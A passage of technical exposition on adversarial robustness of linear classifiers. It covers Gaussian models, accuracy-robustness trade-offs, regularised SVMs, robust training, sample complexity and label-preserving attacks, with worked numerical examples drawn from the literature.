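where I is the identity matrix and τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. The classifier behaves as if every direction had an extra variance of τ. In the two-dimensional example, a budget of 0.5 makes τ about 0.26. This raises the variance of the first coordinate only from 1 to 1.26, but that of the second from 0.01 to 0.27. The weights become (1.59, 1.13) instead of (2, 30).

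The best classifier at each budget compares with the other two as follows:

| ℓ2 budget | Tilt of the most robust classifier | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the most accurate classifier | Robust accuracy of the nearest centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76° | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| 0.3 | 54° | 99.4% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 98.6% | 94.5% | 29% | 93.8% |
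| 1 | 9° | 98.2% | 85.2% | under 0.01% | 84.9% |

At a budget of 0.1, the most accurate classifier is nearly optimal and clearly more robust than the nearest centroid classifier, despite its 78° tilt. The nearest centroid classifier becomes the more robust of the two only at a budget of about 0.21. So we can't tell from the tilting angle alone which of two classifiers is more robust.

The best tilt falls as the budget grows and approaches zero as the budget approaches ‖μ‖₂, which is 2.02 here. But at every budget in the table, the most robust classifier still has some tilt, so it is never the nearest centroid classifier. In a related analysis of Gaussian classes, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes vulnerability to a mismatch between the data's covariance and the norm that limits the attacker, and proves that robust training can reduce the largest possible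 angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the class means.

### When robustness costs accuracy

The most accurate classifier is also the most robust when the classes are balanced, the variance is the same in every direction, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. The most damaging shift z then points along μ, so μ − z is a shorter version of μ, and the best weight vector keeps its direction at every budget. Bhagoji and colleagues show that the same is true for unequal variances if the attacker's budget has the same shape as the data's spread, allowing larger changes in directions where the data vary more.

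Kumano proves that, with an ordinary ℓ2 budget, the most robust classifier has strictly lower standard accuracy whenever the budget is positive and μ has components along directions with at least two different variances. If all of μ's components lie along directions with the same variance, the classifier loses no accuracy. Kumano states the theorem for linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, after robust training on unlimited data. These transformers learn each new task from labelled examples in their input and then act as linear classifiers.

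The theorem follows from the two weight formulas. In a direction with variance λ, the robust classifier's weight is λ/(λ + τ) times the most accurate classifier's weight. Different variances give different factors, about 0.80 and 0.04 in the example with a budget of 0.5, so the two weight vectors can't be parallel. Only Σ⁻¹μ and its positive multiples reach the highest accuracy, so the robust classifier must be less accurate. The loss in accuracy can be small. In the example, it is about 1.4 percentage points at a budget of 0.5 and about 0.005 percentage points at a budget of 0.1.

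ℓ∞ attacks usually force a trade-off even when all the variances are equal. Suppose that every coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that μ has one entry of 2 and 10,000 entries of 0.03. The most accurate weight vector is μ itself, so this is the nearest centroid classifier and has no tilt. Its accuracy is Φ(√13), or 99.98%, as in the two-dimensional example. Its ℓ1 norm is 302, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 reduces its accuracy to Φ((13 − 0.05 × 302)/√13), or 28%.

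Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best ℓ∞ attack here moves every entry of μ towards zero by the budget, stopping at zero. A budget of 0.05 therefore reduces the entries for all 10,000 weak coordinates to zero. The most robust classifier uses only the strong coordinate and has 97.7% standard accuracy and 97.4% robust accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) gives more general conditions under which the most accurate classifier has a robust error rate near one half, but a classifier that first projects the data onto a suitable subspace remains robust.

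Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, work out exactly when balanced classes avoid the ℓ∞ trade-off. If the coordinates are independent, the nonzero entries of μ must all have the same magnitude, which must be at least ε. They call this symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice".

But they also prove that, for small budgets, the loss in standard accuracy is at most proportional to ε². Turning the weights slightly away from those of the most accurate classifier barely lowers accuracy, because accuracy is at its maximum there. With the 10,001 coordinates above, the most robust classifier for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 is only about 0.005 percentage points less accurate. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues point out that practical training methods rarely achieve such a small loss, so this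 trade-off can't account for all the accuracy that robust training loses in practice.

Class imbalance is a separate source of conflict. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, study it for ℓ2 attacks on data with a variance of 1 in every direction. If class +1 makes up a share π of the data, the best boundary under attack is still perpendicular to μ, but its distance from the midpoint of the class means is

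ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(‖μ‖₂ − ε))

measured towards class +1. An attack in effect brings the class means closer together, so the input is weaker evidence and the classifier should rely more on how common each class is.

In their illustration, 20% of inputs belong to class +1, ‖μ‖₂ is 1 and the budget is 0.5. The boundary moves from 0.69 to 1.39, beyond the mean of the rarer class. Standard accuracy falls from 88.8% to 86.3%, while robust accuracy rises from 79.2% to 81.4%. Under attack, the most accurate classifier therefore does slightly worse than always guessing the more common class, which would give 80%.

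Class imbalance normally makes classification easier, because guessing the more common class is right more often. But Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that a slight imbalance can lower the most robust classifier's standard accuracy. If ‖μ‖₂ is 1 and the budget is 0.75, changing the class shares from 50:50 to 55:45 lowers this classifier's standard accuracy from 84.1% to 83.2%, while the highest possible standard accuracy rises to 84.3%.

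With three classes, the most robust classifier can be one that never predicts one of them. Suppose three equally common classes have means of −1, 0 and 1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier puts boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 and is right 58.9% of the time, but an attack with a budget of 0.3 reduces this to 43.9%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class is right 56.1% of the time, and 50.5% under the same attack. An attacker can push inputs out of the middle region from both sides, so a narrow region protects few members of the middle class and makes the other two classes easier to attack. Dobriban and colleagues prove that when the middle class is rare enough, the best classifier with two parallel flat boundaries never predicts it. They conjecture that no other shape of boundary does better, but prove this only in some cases.

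### What a curved boundary can add

In the balanced two-Gaussian model, the most robust classifier is linear for every norm. No deep network can therefore exceed the 94.5% robust accuracy in the two-dimensional example, however large the network or its training set. The distance between the classes, the way they spread and the size of the budget determine this limit. Dobriban and colleagues prove the same result differently for ℓ2 attacks and equal variances, and their proof also covers unequal class sizes. It relies on the fact that half-spaces gain the least probability of all regions with the same Gaussian probability when they expand by ε in every direction. They also prove, for one-dimensional data and under some technical conditions, that a classifier must have nearly linear decision regions if its robust error is close to the lowest possible standard error.

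At a budget of 0.5, no classifier can avoid the fall in accuracy from 99.98% to 94.5%. The further fall to 29%, however, comes from choosing weights for standard accuracy alone, and another linear classifier avoids it. Neither fall is due to the boundary being flat.

In the two-Gaussian model, both classes have the same covariance and differ only in their means, so a linear score captures everything that distinguishes them. This isn't true for the images of a single line, where only a curved boundary can use the line's direction.

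Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the limit for real images without assuming a Gaussian distribution. If two images from opposite classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the same point, where any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Matching as many such pairs as possible gives a minimum error rate for all classifiers, linear or not.

They applied this to 2,000 images each of handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST. Under ℓ2 attacks, a convolutional network they had trained to be robust made more errors than the minimum at larger budgets, and above 3.8 its training no longer converged. In ℓ∞, the two digits were so well separated that the minimum was of little interest. This suggests that the data alone don't force the 99% error rate that Goodfellow and his co-authors produced in logistic regression on the same two digits. The estimated minimum is optimistic, however,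 because a larger sample would contain more close pairs.

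## Whether regularisation, robust training or more data removes the fragility

A linear classifier trained only for standard accuracy can be fragile even with unlimited data. Fitting a finite training set closely can make it far more fragile than the data require. Tanay and Griffin argue that regularisation prevents this extra fragility, and their experiments with linear SVMs largely support this, provided the penalty applies to the original pixel values.

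### How the size of the weights changes the objective

The SVM and logistic regression both calculate an example's loss from its label y times its score. Tanay and Griffin (2018) point out that this product is ‖w‖₂ times the example's signed distance to the boundary. Rescaling w and b together leaves the boundary where it is but changes how much near and distant examples matter to the loss.

Suppose three training examples have signed distances of 2, 0.5 and −0.1, so the classifier gets only the last one wrong. If ‖w‖₂ is 100, y times the score is 200, 50 and −10, and the hinge losses are 0, 0 and 11. Training can lower the total loss only by moving the boundary towards or past the misclassified example, and keeping the other two far away doesn't reduce it. If ‖w‖₂ is 0.1, the losses are 0.8, 0.95 and 1.01. Moving any example one unit farther onto its correct side now lowers the total by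 0.1, so the best boundary is the one with the largest mean signed distance.

The logistic loss behaves the same way at both extremes. A weak penalty lets w grow, so training concentrates on misclassified examples. A strong penalty keeps w short and, when the classes are equally common, turns the classifier towards the nearest centroid classifier, because the mean signed distance is then proportional to the cosine of the tilting angle. But the intercept cancels out of the mean signed distance, so a very strong penalty can put the boundary in the wrong place even when its direction is right. Some of Tanay and Griffin's most strongly regularised SVMs, such as one for 1s and 8s, had very high error rates for this reason.

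In one experiment, SVMs were trained on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images of each digit and 81 regularisation strengths. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker regularisation, the boundary tilted towards low-variance directions to fit a few training images that were hard to classify. Whether the tilt became extreme depended on how hard the two digits were to tell apart; 7s and 9s, for example, are much harder to separate than 0s and 1s.

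### Linear SVMs with strong and weak regularisation

The half-black and half-white images allow a cleaner test, because the most robust linear classifier for them is also the most accurate. In their first paper, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of these images with images of random pixels. Nothing in a random image indicates its label, so any classifier gets about half of them wrong, and the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%.

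A soft-margin SVM, which accepts some training errors in return for a shorter w, had a tilting angle of 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3°. Its training error was 2.2%, a little below 2.5%, so it had overfitted slightly. A hard-margin SVM, which accepts no training errors, had a tilting angle of 0.97 of a right angle, or about 87°.

Any two random images differ in thousands of pixels, so the hard-margin SVM could find a direction that separated all the training images by label. This separation did not carry over to new images. The hard-margin SVM maximises the smallest distance in the training set. Here that added tilt, which by the cosine identity cut the mean signed distance from about 34 to about 1.6. The perturbations that fooled the SVM were barely perceptible and looked like noise.

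Both SVMs are linear and have 10,000 inputs, and their data come from the same source, so only the regularisation can explain the difference. This is strong evidence against treating linearity or dimension as the cause, although the problem is still artificial.

The handwritten 3s and 7s gave a similar result without deliberate corruption. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs with seven values of the parameter C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10. C sets how heavily training errors count relative to the length of w, so a larger C means weaker regularisation. The tilting angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from about 4° to about 83°. At 83°, the mean signed distance is about an eighth of its value without tilt. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01, the middle value. For C of 0.1 or more, the training error approached zero while the test error rose.

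If the angle was also about halfway between its extremes at C = 0.01, the most accurate of the seven SVMs had a tilt of roughly 45° and kept about 70% of the nearest centroid classifier's mean signed distance. Choosing the penalty that gives the lowest test error would then remove about half of the tilt that the weakest regularisation produces, and the remaining tilt improves accuracy. But no penalty can move the class means farther apart, so regularisation does not change the limit that Fawzi and his co-authors identified.

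Tanay and Griffin also measured which directions the boundary tilted towards. They sorted the 783 directions perpendicular to the line between the class means by variance and divided them into 27 groups. With moderate regularisation, the boundary tilted mainly towards high-variance directions, and the weights had smooth patterns. With weak regularisation, the tilt shifted towards low-variance directions, and the weights looked like random noise. The best SVM used each group roughly in proportion to its standard deviation. None of the SVMs tilted towards directions in which the data did not vary.

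### When the penalty applies to rescaled pixels

Tanay and Griffin tried two standard ways to rescale data before fitting a classifier to the 3s and 7s. Pixelwise normalisation gives every pixel the same variance. Whitening rotates the data onto their principal components and then gives each component the same variance. They chose C for the best performance each time, and accuracy improved slightly, with test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%.

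With preprocessing, the tilt was more extreme than at any of the seven levels without it. Converted back to pixel units, the weight vector had a tilting angle of 0.95 of a right angle after normalisation and 1.00, to two decimal places, after whitening. After normalisation, a few pixels near the edge of the image dominated the weight vector, so changing pixels outside the digit could change the answer. After whitening, changes with an ℓ2 size of around 10⁻¹⁸ were enough, though saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them.

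This happens because the penalty applies to the weights on the rescaled pixels. If a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.001, normalisation multiplies its values by 1,000, so a weight of 1 on the rescaled pixel is equivalent to a weight of 1,000 on the original. The penalty is still calculated from the weight of 1. Whitening has the same effect in every low-variance direction. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment, rounding errors had left a small variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. They note that setting a minimum variance before rescaling would avoid this extreme case.

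A stronger penalty does not always remove the fragility. If the data are whitened first, the penalty pulls the classifier towards the nearest centroid classifier for the whitened data. In the two-Gaussian model, that classifier has weight vector Σ⁻¹μ in pixel units. It is the most accurate classifier, but it can be very fragile. In the earlier two-dimensional example with μ = (2, 0.3), a strong penalty gives weights proportional to (2, 0.3) without whitening and, in pixel units, (2, 30) with whitening, which is a tilt of 78°.

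### Training on the worst case

Robust training builds the attacker's budget into the loss by fitting the classifier to the worst permitted version of each example. For a neural network, this requires a search for a damaging change at every step. For a linear classifier, the worst change has an exact formula. The hinge and logistic losses never fall when y times the score falls, so the worst change is the one that lowers y times the score the most. That reduction is ε times the dual norm of w, whatever the example. Robust training therefore minimises the average of

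loss( y(w·x + b) − ε × dual norm of w )

For both losses this function is convex, so standard methods can find its global minimum. With the hinge loss, each example contributes

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε × dual norm of w)

The extra term in the robust hinge loss grows with the size of w, as an ordinary penalty does. An ordinary penalty applies however far the examples are from the boundary, but this term is inside the loss, so it has no effect on an example that is far enough away on the correct side. If a boundary has every training example on the correct side and more than ε away, scaling up its weights reduces the robust hinge loss to zero. Among such boundaries, robust training alone therefore does not favour one that is much farther from the examples.

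Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that an ordinary penalty is exactly equivalent to robust training against a different attacker. This attacker has a single budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples in any way, so the sizes of all the changes add up to at most c. If no flat boundary separates the training data, the worst total hinge loss is

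total hinge loss on the original data + c × dual norm of w

The proof has two steps. First, changing one example by a distance t raises its loss by at most t times the dual norm of w, so an attacker with a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c times the dual norm. Second, the attacker can always reach this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, because its hinge loss is already positive and increases linearly with the change. Such an example always exists because the data are not separable. For ℓ2 changes, the penalty is on ‖w‖₂. The usual SVM penalises its square instead, but varying the strength of either penalty gives essentially the same set of classifiers.

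Tanay and Griffin cite this theorem in support of their view that overfitting causes tilt and that regularisation reduces it. The theorem only partly supports this view, because it assumes a much weaker attacker than the one who produces adversarial examples. With 10,000 training examples and c = 10, the attacker can move one example by 10 or all of them by 0.001 each. To cover an attacker who can move every example by ε, one could set c to ε times the number of examples. The penalised loss is then never lower than the robust loss, but it can be much higher, because the penalty also counts attacks on examples far from the boundary. Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data, and they thought that letting the attacker move every example by the full amount was too pessimistic for that purpose.

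Their theorem also explains the failure after preprocessing. They observe that equalising the features' variances amounts to assuming that disturbances are larger in directions where the data vary more. A penalty on the rescaled weights protects against such disturbances, but gives little protection against an attacker who can change a nearly constant pixel as much as any other.

### How many examples robustness needs

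Any guarantee from robust training covers only the training examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that achieving robustness on new inputs can take far more data than achieving standard accuracy.

"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" uses the two-Gaussian model with ‖μ‖₂ = √d, so a typical entry of μ has size about 1. Every coordinate has the same standard deviation σ, which is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example (x, y) is then enough for 99% standard accuracy, with yx as the weight vector. For an ℓ∞ budget ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, using the average of yx over n examples as the weight vector gives 99% robust accuracy if n is at least a constant times ε²√d.

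They also prove that no other method can do much better, whether or not it produces a linear classifier. The proof assumes that the entries of μ come from a standard normal distribution and that σ is a constant times d^(1/4). If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to the error of random guessing.

To see where the gap comes from, suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, every entry of μ is 1, and σ = 5. Training on a single example gives weights of 1 plus random errors with a standard deviation of 5. These errors mostly cancel in the score of a new input, so standard accuracy is above 99.9%. They can't cancel in the ℓ1 norm, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700, compared with 10,000 without errors. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can therefore shift the score by about 10,200, slightly more than its mean of 10,000, and robust accuracy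 is about half. With four training examples, the errors are half as large, ‖w‖₁ is about 21,500, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%.

Here, learning a robust classifier takes more data as the number of coordinates grows, even though a classifier with the true weights would be very robust. With 100 million coordinates and σ = 50, one training example still gives standard accuracy above 99.9%, but 100 examples give robust accuracy of only about 25% under the same budget.

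Dan and colleagues ask how quickly the robust error approaches the lowest possible value, rather than when it falls below 1%. Their results allow any covariance matrix and any norm. If r is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the separation between the classes that remains after the best attack, their method's excess robust error is at most of order

r × e^(−r²/8) × d/n

They prove that no method's worst-case rate over problems with the same r can improve on this one by more than lower-order factors in r. They assume only that r is not close to zero, since otherwise no classifier can do much better than guessing.

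The same formula applies to standard accuracy if r is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. Robust and standard learning therefore both improve in proportion to n/d, but with different constants. For an ℓ2 attack with budget ε on data with variance 1 in every direction, the robust constant is larger by a factor of roughly e^(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). If ‖μ‖₂ is 3, the factor is about 1.3 for a budget of 0.1 and about 12 for a budget of 1. If the budget and ‖μ‖₂ grow with the number of coordinates d, the factor can be exponential in d.

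More data also won't correct a method that converges to the wrong weight vector. In the averaging method of Schmidt and colleagues, the weight vector approaches μ as n grows, but μ is generally not the most robust choice against ℓ∞ attacks.

 

Dan and colleagues show this with 50 coordinates of variance 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. In one case, the first entry of μ is 0.6 and the other 49 are 0.1. The best robust accuracy is 69.1%, but the averaging method levels off at 62.8% however many examples it has. Their method estimates μ and Σ, finds the best attack on those estimates, and uses the most accurate weights for the attacked data, so its error keeps falling with more examples.

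Training for robust accuracy can also reduce the amount of data needed. In the earlier example with one useful coordinate and 10,000 noise coordinates, chance weights with an average size of 0.008 cut the ℓ∞ distance from 3 to 0.11. If the variances are known, Dan and colleagues' method with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 moves every estimated mean towards zero by 0.04, stopping at zero. The useful weight falls only from 3 to 2.96, while nearly all the chance weights become zero, and the ℓ∞ distance returns to almost 3. This works because the useful weight is much larger than the chance weights, which is not the case when the class difference is spread over all the coordinates, as in the lower bound above.

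In another of Schmidt and colleagues' models, robustness is harder to learn with a linear classifier than with a nonlinear one. Every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is on the order of d^(−1/4). One training example is again enough for 99% standard accuracy. For an ℓ∞ budget ε below 3τ, a linear classifier needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to do appreciably better than guessing under attack. But a nonlinear classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it also reaches 99% robust accuracy with one example. Rounding works only because the unmodified data take two values.

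### Data with a gap between the classes

Gaussian classes overlap, so the lowest robust error is higher than the lowest standard error. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, remove this difference by assuming that some linear classifier makes no errors, even under attacks of size ε. They also assume that the ratio of the data's ℓ2 diameter to its ℓ2 margin is bounded by a constant greater than 20.

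The hard-margin SVM then has an expected standard error of at most a constant divided by n, regardless of the number of coordinates d. But they prove that for every learning method, there is some distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. This lower bound holds for every ℓp attack with p above 1, including ℓ∞.

A robust boundary is hard to learn when the gap between the classes is only just wide enough for one. Many boundaries separate the classes, but only one stays ε away from both. Finding it requires examples near the edges of the classes, which a learner doesn't need if it only has to separate the classes. The number of examples needed near the edges grows with d.

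If the gap is wider than the attack requires, the dependence on d can disappear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the perceptron, a classic method that goes through the training examples one at a time. Their version applies the worst permitted change to each example and, if the current classifier gets the result wrong, adds y times the altered example to w. Its expected robust error is at most of order

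(diameter of the data after all permitted changes / remaining margin)² / n

The diameter and the remaining margin are both ℓ2 distances, even for ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ change of ε in every coordinate has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so the diameter can still depend on the number of coordinates. For the clean half-black and half-white images and an ℓ2 budget of 5, the diameter is 110 and the remaining margin is about 30, so the squared ratio is only about 13. Enlarging the images and the budget in proportion leaves this ratio unchanged.

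### Which penalty suits which attack

Learning rates leave out constants that can matter in practice. Two related papers calculate the errors exactly in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of coordinates d grow together at a fixed ratio. In both, the inputs come from a single Gaussian centred on zero, and a true weight vector determines the labels, possibly with noise. The errors then depend on a few quantities, such as the alignment between the learned and true weights, that solve a small set of equations. Simulations with 1,000 coordinates agree closely with these results.

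*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) compares different penalties in robust training, tuning the strength of each. For ℓ∞ attacks, an ℓ1 penalty works better than an ℓ2 penalty when examples are scarce and the attacker's budget is large. The ℓ1 norm is the dual norm for these attacks, so penalising it directly limits how far an attack can shift the classifier's score. With 10,000 coordinates, ‖w‖₁ can reach 100 even when ‖w‖₂ is limited to 1.

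The advantage depends on the attack budget. Without an attack, the ℓ2 penalty is expected to be better for these Gaussian data. With as many examples as coordinates, the best penalty changes smoothly from ℓ2 to ℓ1 as the budget grows, and at intermediate budgets a norm between the two is best. For attacks that can change some directions more than others, penalising the corresponding dual norm again gave the lowest robust error.

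Vilucchio and colleagues note that gradient descent without an explicit penalty still behaves like training with an ℓ2 penalty that weakens as training continues. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies this implicit bias in robust training, and *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies how robust training progresses under stochastic gradient descent.

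### What defending fragile features gains

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) divides the robust error into the standard error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push across the boundary. Without label noise, the standard error is the angle between the learned and true weights, measured relative to the data's covariance, divided by 180°. A smaller angle lowers the standard error but, for a fixed attack strength, raises the boundary error.

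The boundary error can't vanish in this model, because the data have no gap at the true boundary. If every coordinate has variance 1, even the true weights have a robust error of about 8% under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Those attacks also cross the true boundary, so it is debatable whether they should count as adversarial. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* instead studies label-preserving attacks in the same limit.

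Tanner and colleagues prove that when all the features are of one type, equally variable and equally exposed to attack, the benefit of robust training vanishes as data become plentiful. Its standard and robust errors differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant divided by n/d. With less data, robust training does make a difference, and its effect is not just that of an ℓ2 penalty. When they tuned an ℓ2 penalty for the lowest standard error, the result still depended on the budget used in training.

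The situation changes when some features are robust and others fragile. Tanner and colleagues gave two groups of features the same usefulness for predicting the label but different robustness, and varied how strongly training protected each group. Stronger protection of the fragile group raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error, even when data were plentiful. They derive a condition under which the robust error falls overall, and this condition always holds when the attack budget is small enough.

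Protecting all features equally also worked well, because a uniform attack already does the most damage to fragile features. In the previous section's two-dimensional example, the most robust classifier likewise shrinks the weight on the low-variance coordinate far more than the weight on the other coordinate. Tanner and colleagues found similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

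Whether protection lowers accuracy depends on the direction of the attack. If the attacker mainly exploits directions that are irrelevant to the true label, strong enough robust training reduces the boundary error to zero without lowering accuracy. If the attack is concentrated along the true weight vector, protection does lower accuracy, and the best training budget is intermediate and has to be found by validation.

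## Which perturbations count as adversarial

Researchers disagree about why linear classifiers are fragile partly because they count different perturbations as adversarial, so a classifier can be fragile by one criterion and safe by another. Fawzi and colleagues call a classifier fragile if ρ, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, is far smaller than κ, the average distance from a training input to the nearest one of the opposite class. Tanay and Griffin call an input's mirror image across the decision boundary adversarial if it doesn't belong to the other class. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (ICML 2026), Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro count only label-preserving attacks, which change the classifier's answer but leave the score of the true label rule unchanged.

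### What to compare the new answer with

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three kinds of definition of adversarial examples. Each compares the classifier's answer on the altered input with something different: its answer on the original input, as in ρ; the true label of the original input, as in robust accuracy; or the true label of the altered input. All three comparisons agree if the classifier was right on the original input and no permitted change alters the true label.

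A classifier identical to the true rule has no adversarial examples if the standard is the altered input's true label, because it is never wrong about an altered input. But its answer changes whenever an attacker pushes an input across the true boundary, and each change counts as an error under robust accuracy.

A poor classifier can also look robust. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" for a string of bits only if certain bits are all 1. These rules are linear classifiers, with a weight of 1 on each of those bits and an intercept that makes the score positive only when all of them are 1. Suppose the true rule checks 5 bits, and the learned rule checks the same 5 and 95 others. On random bits the learned rule almost always outputs "no", which is right about 97% of the time. An attacker has to flip 50 bits on average to change its output to "yes". But flipping 2.5 bits on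 average is enough to make the learned rule wrong, because the correct answer becomes "yes" and the learned rule still outputs "no".

Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the classifier's prediction with the altered input's true label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this is usually impossible in practice because nobody has labels for the altered inputs. Instead, researchers usually allow only small perturbations and assume that the true label stays the same.

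### Attacks perpendicular to the true weight vector

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro avoid the problem of missing labels by studying problems in which the true rule is known and linear, with weight vector w\*. The probability of class +1 depends only on the true score w\*·x. A perturbation δ leaves this score unchanged exactly when w\*·δ = 0, so a label-preserving attack has to be perpendicular to w\*.

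Let φ be the angle between the learned weight vector w and w\*. The part of w that lies along w\* contributes nothing to w·δ. The rest of w has length ‖w‖₂ sin φ, so an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the learned score by at most ε‖w‖₂ sin φ. The budget needed to reach the learned boundary is therefore

|w·x + b| / (‖w‖₂ sin φ)

which is the ordinary distance to the boundary divided by sin φ. If φ is 90°, preserving the label costs the attacker nothing. At 30° the required budget doubles, and at 3° it is about 19 times the ordinary distance. At 0° no budget is enough.

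This criterion is stricter than it needs to be, because it excludes some changes that preserve the true label, such as one that lowers the true score from 5 to 1. The share of inputs on which these attacks succeed is therefore a lower bound on the share for which some label-preserving change can cause an error.

The angle φ can differ greatly from the tilting angle. In the two-Gaussian model, the probability of each class depends only on (Σ⁻¹μ)·x, so w\* is the weight vector of the most accurate classifier. In the earlier example with μ = (2, 0.3) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, that classifier has a tilting angle of 78°, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduces its accuracy to 29%. Yet its φ is zero, so it has no label-preserving attacks. The nearest centroid classifier has no tilt, but it is 78° from w\*. Label-preserving attacks on it need only about 2% more budget than ordinary ones, though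 they still have to be large, at about 2.07 for an input at a class mean.

For other norms, a label-preserving attack exists when

|w·x + b| ≤ ε × (smallest dual norm of w − t·w\* over all numbers t)

When δ is perpendicular to w\*, subtracting any multiple t·w\* from w doesn't change w·δ. The attacker's shift is therefore at most ε times the dual norm of w − t·w\*, for every t. By a standard result in convex analysis, the attacker can reach the smallest of these bounds.

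For example, let the true weights be w\* = (1, 1), the learned weights be w = (3, 1), and x = (3, 1), with no intercepts. The learned score is 10, so an unrestricted ℓ∞ attack needs a budget of 10/(3 + 1) = 2.5 to bring it to zero. An attack that preserves the label by keeping the true score fixed has to raise one coordinate by as much as it lowers the other. It needs a budget of 5, which moves x to (−2, 6), where the learned score is zero and the true score is still 4.

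### How many inputs are vulnerable

Suppose the inputs come from a single Gaussian centred on zero, with covariance Σ, and the classifier has no intercept. Then w·x is Gaussian with variance wᵀΣw, and the probability that an input has a label-preserving attack is

2Φ( ε × (smallest dual norm of w − t·w\*) / √(wᵀΣw) ) − 1

For ℓ2 attacks, the smallest dual norm is ‖w‖₂ sin φ. The formula supports Tanay and Griffin's observation about low-variance directions. Suppose w is at an angle φ = 60° from w\*, the data have variance 1 along w\*, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Then 33% of inputs are vulnerable if the data also have variance 1 in the direction in which w deviates from w\*, and 61% are vulnerable if the variance in that direction is only 0.01.

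Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro then let the number of coordinates d grow while giving each coordinate a variance of 1/d. For ℓ2 attacks the probability becomes

2Φ(ε√d sin φ) − 1

With φ = 30° and ε = 0.1, this is 38% for 100 coordinates and more than 99.999% for 10,000. For any fixed budget and fixed nonzero angle, it approaches 100% as d grows.

This result gives the dimension argument less support than it seems to, because a fixed budget is large in this model. The inputs have a length of about 1 whatever d is, while their typical distance from any flat boundary through the centre is about 1/√d. With 10,000 coordinates, a budget of 0.1 is ten times that distance. If the ℓ2 budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the share of vulnerable inputs doesn't depend on d. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro use this scaling for the rest of their analysis, and the equivalent scaling of 1/d for ℓ∞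 attacks.

In the same model, κ has a weakness as a yardstick. It is the distance to another training input, and the true label can change long before an attacker has moved an input that far. With 10,000 coordinates and a few thousand training inputs, the nearest training input of the opposite class is about 1.4 away, but the average distance to the true boundary is 0.008. Even the true rule is therefore fragile by Fawzi and colleagues' criterion.

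### Separating attacks from ordinary mistakes

The 2026 paper compares the ordinary robust error with two new error rates. The consistent robust error allows only label-preserving changes, but it includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The consistent boundary error leaves those inputs out. Therefore

consistent robust error = standard error + consistent boundary error

If the labels have no noise, the consistent robust error under an ℓ2 budget of ε equals the ordinary robust error under a budget of ε sin φ. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro also prove that the consistent robust error is at least sin φ times the ordinary robust error under the same budget ε.

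For example, suppose the data have variance 1 in every direction, φ is 30° and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The classifier's standard error is 17%, its ordinary robust error is 69% and its consistent robust error is 42%, so label-preserving attacks cause errors on another 25% of inputs. On the same data, the true rule has a consistent robust error of zero but an ordinary robust error of 68%. Ordinary robust error therefore barely distinguishes the classifier from the true rule.

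### Why training leaves some misalignment

If training recovered the direction of w\* exactly, label-preserving attacks would disappear. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro explain that when the number of examples n grows only in proportion to d, and the entries of w\* can take any value in a continuous range, even the best method leaves an angle φ between w and w\*. The standard error of the best method falls in proportion to d/n. With noiseless labels and equal variances, the standard error is φ/180°, so doubling the data roughly halves the angle and doubles the budget that a label-preserving attack needs.

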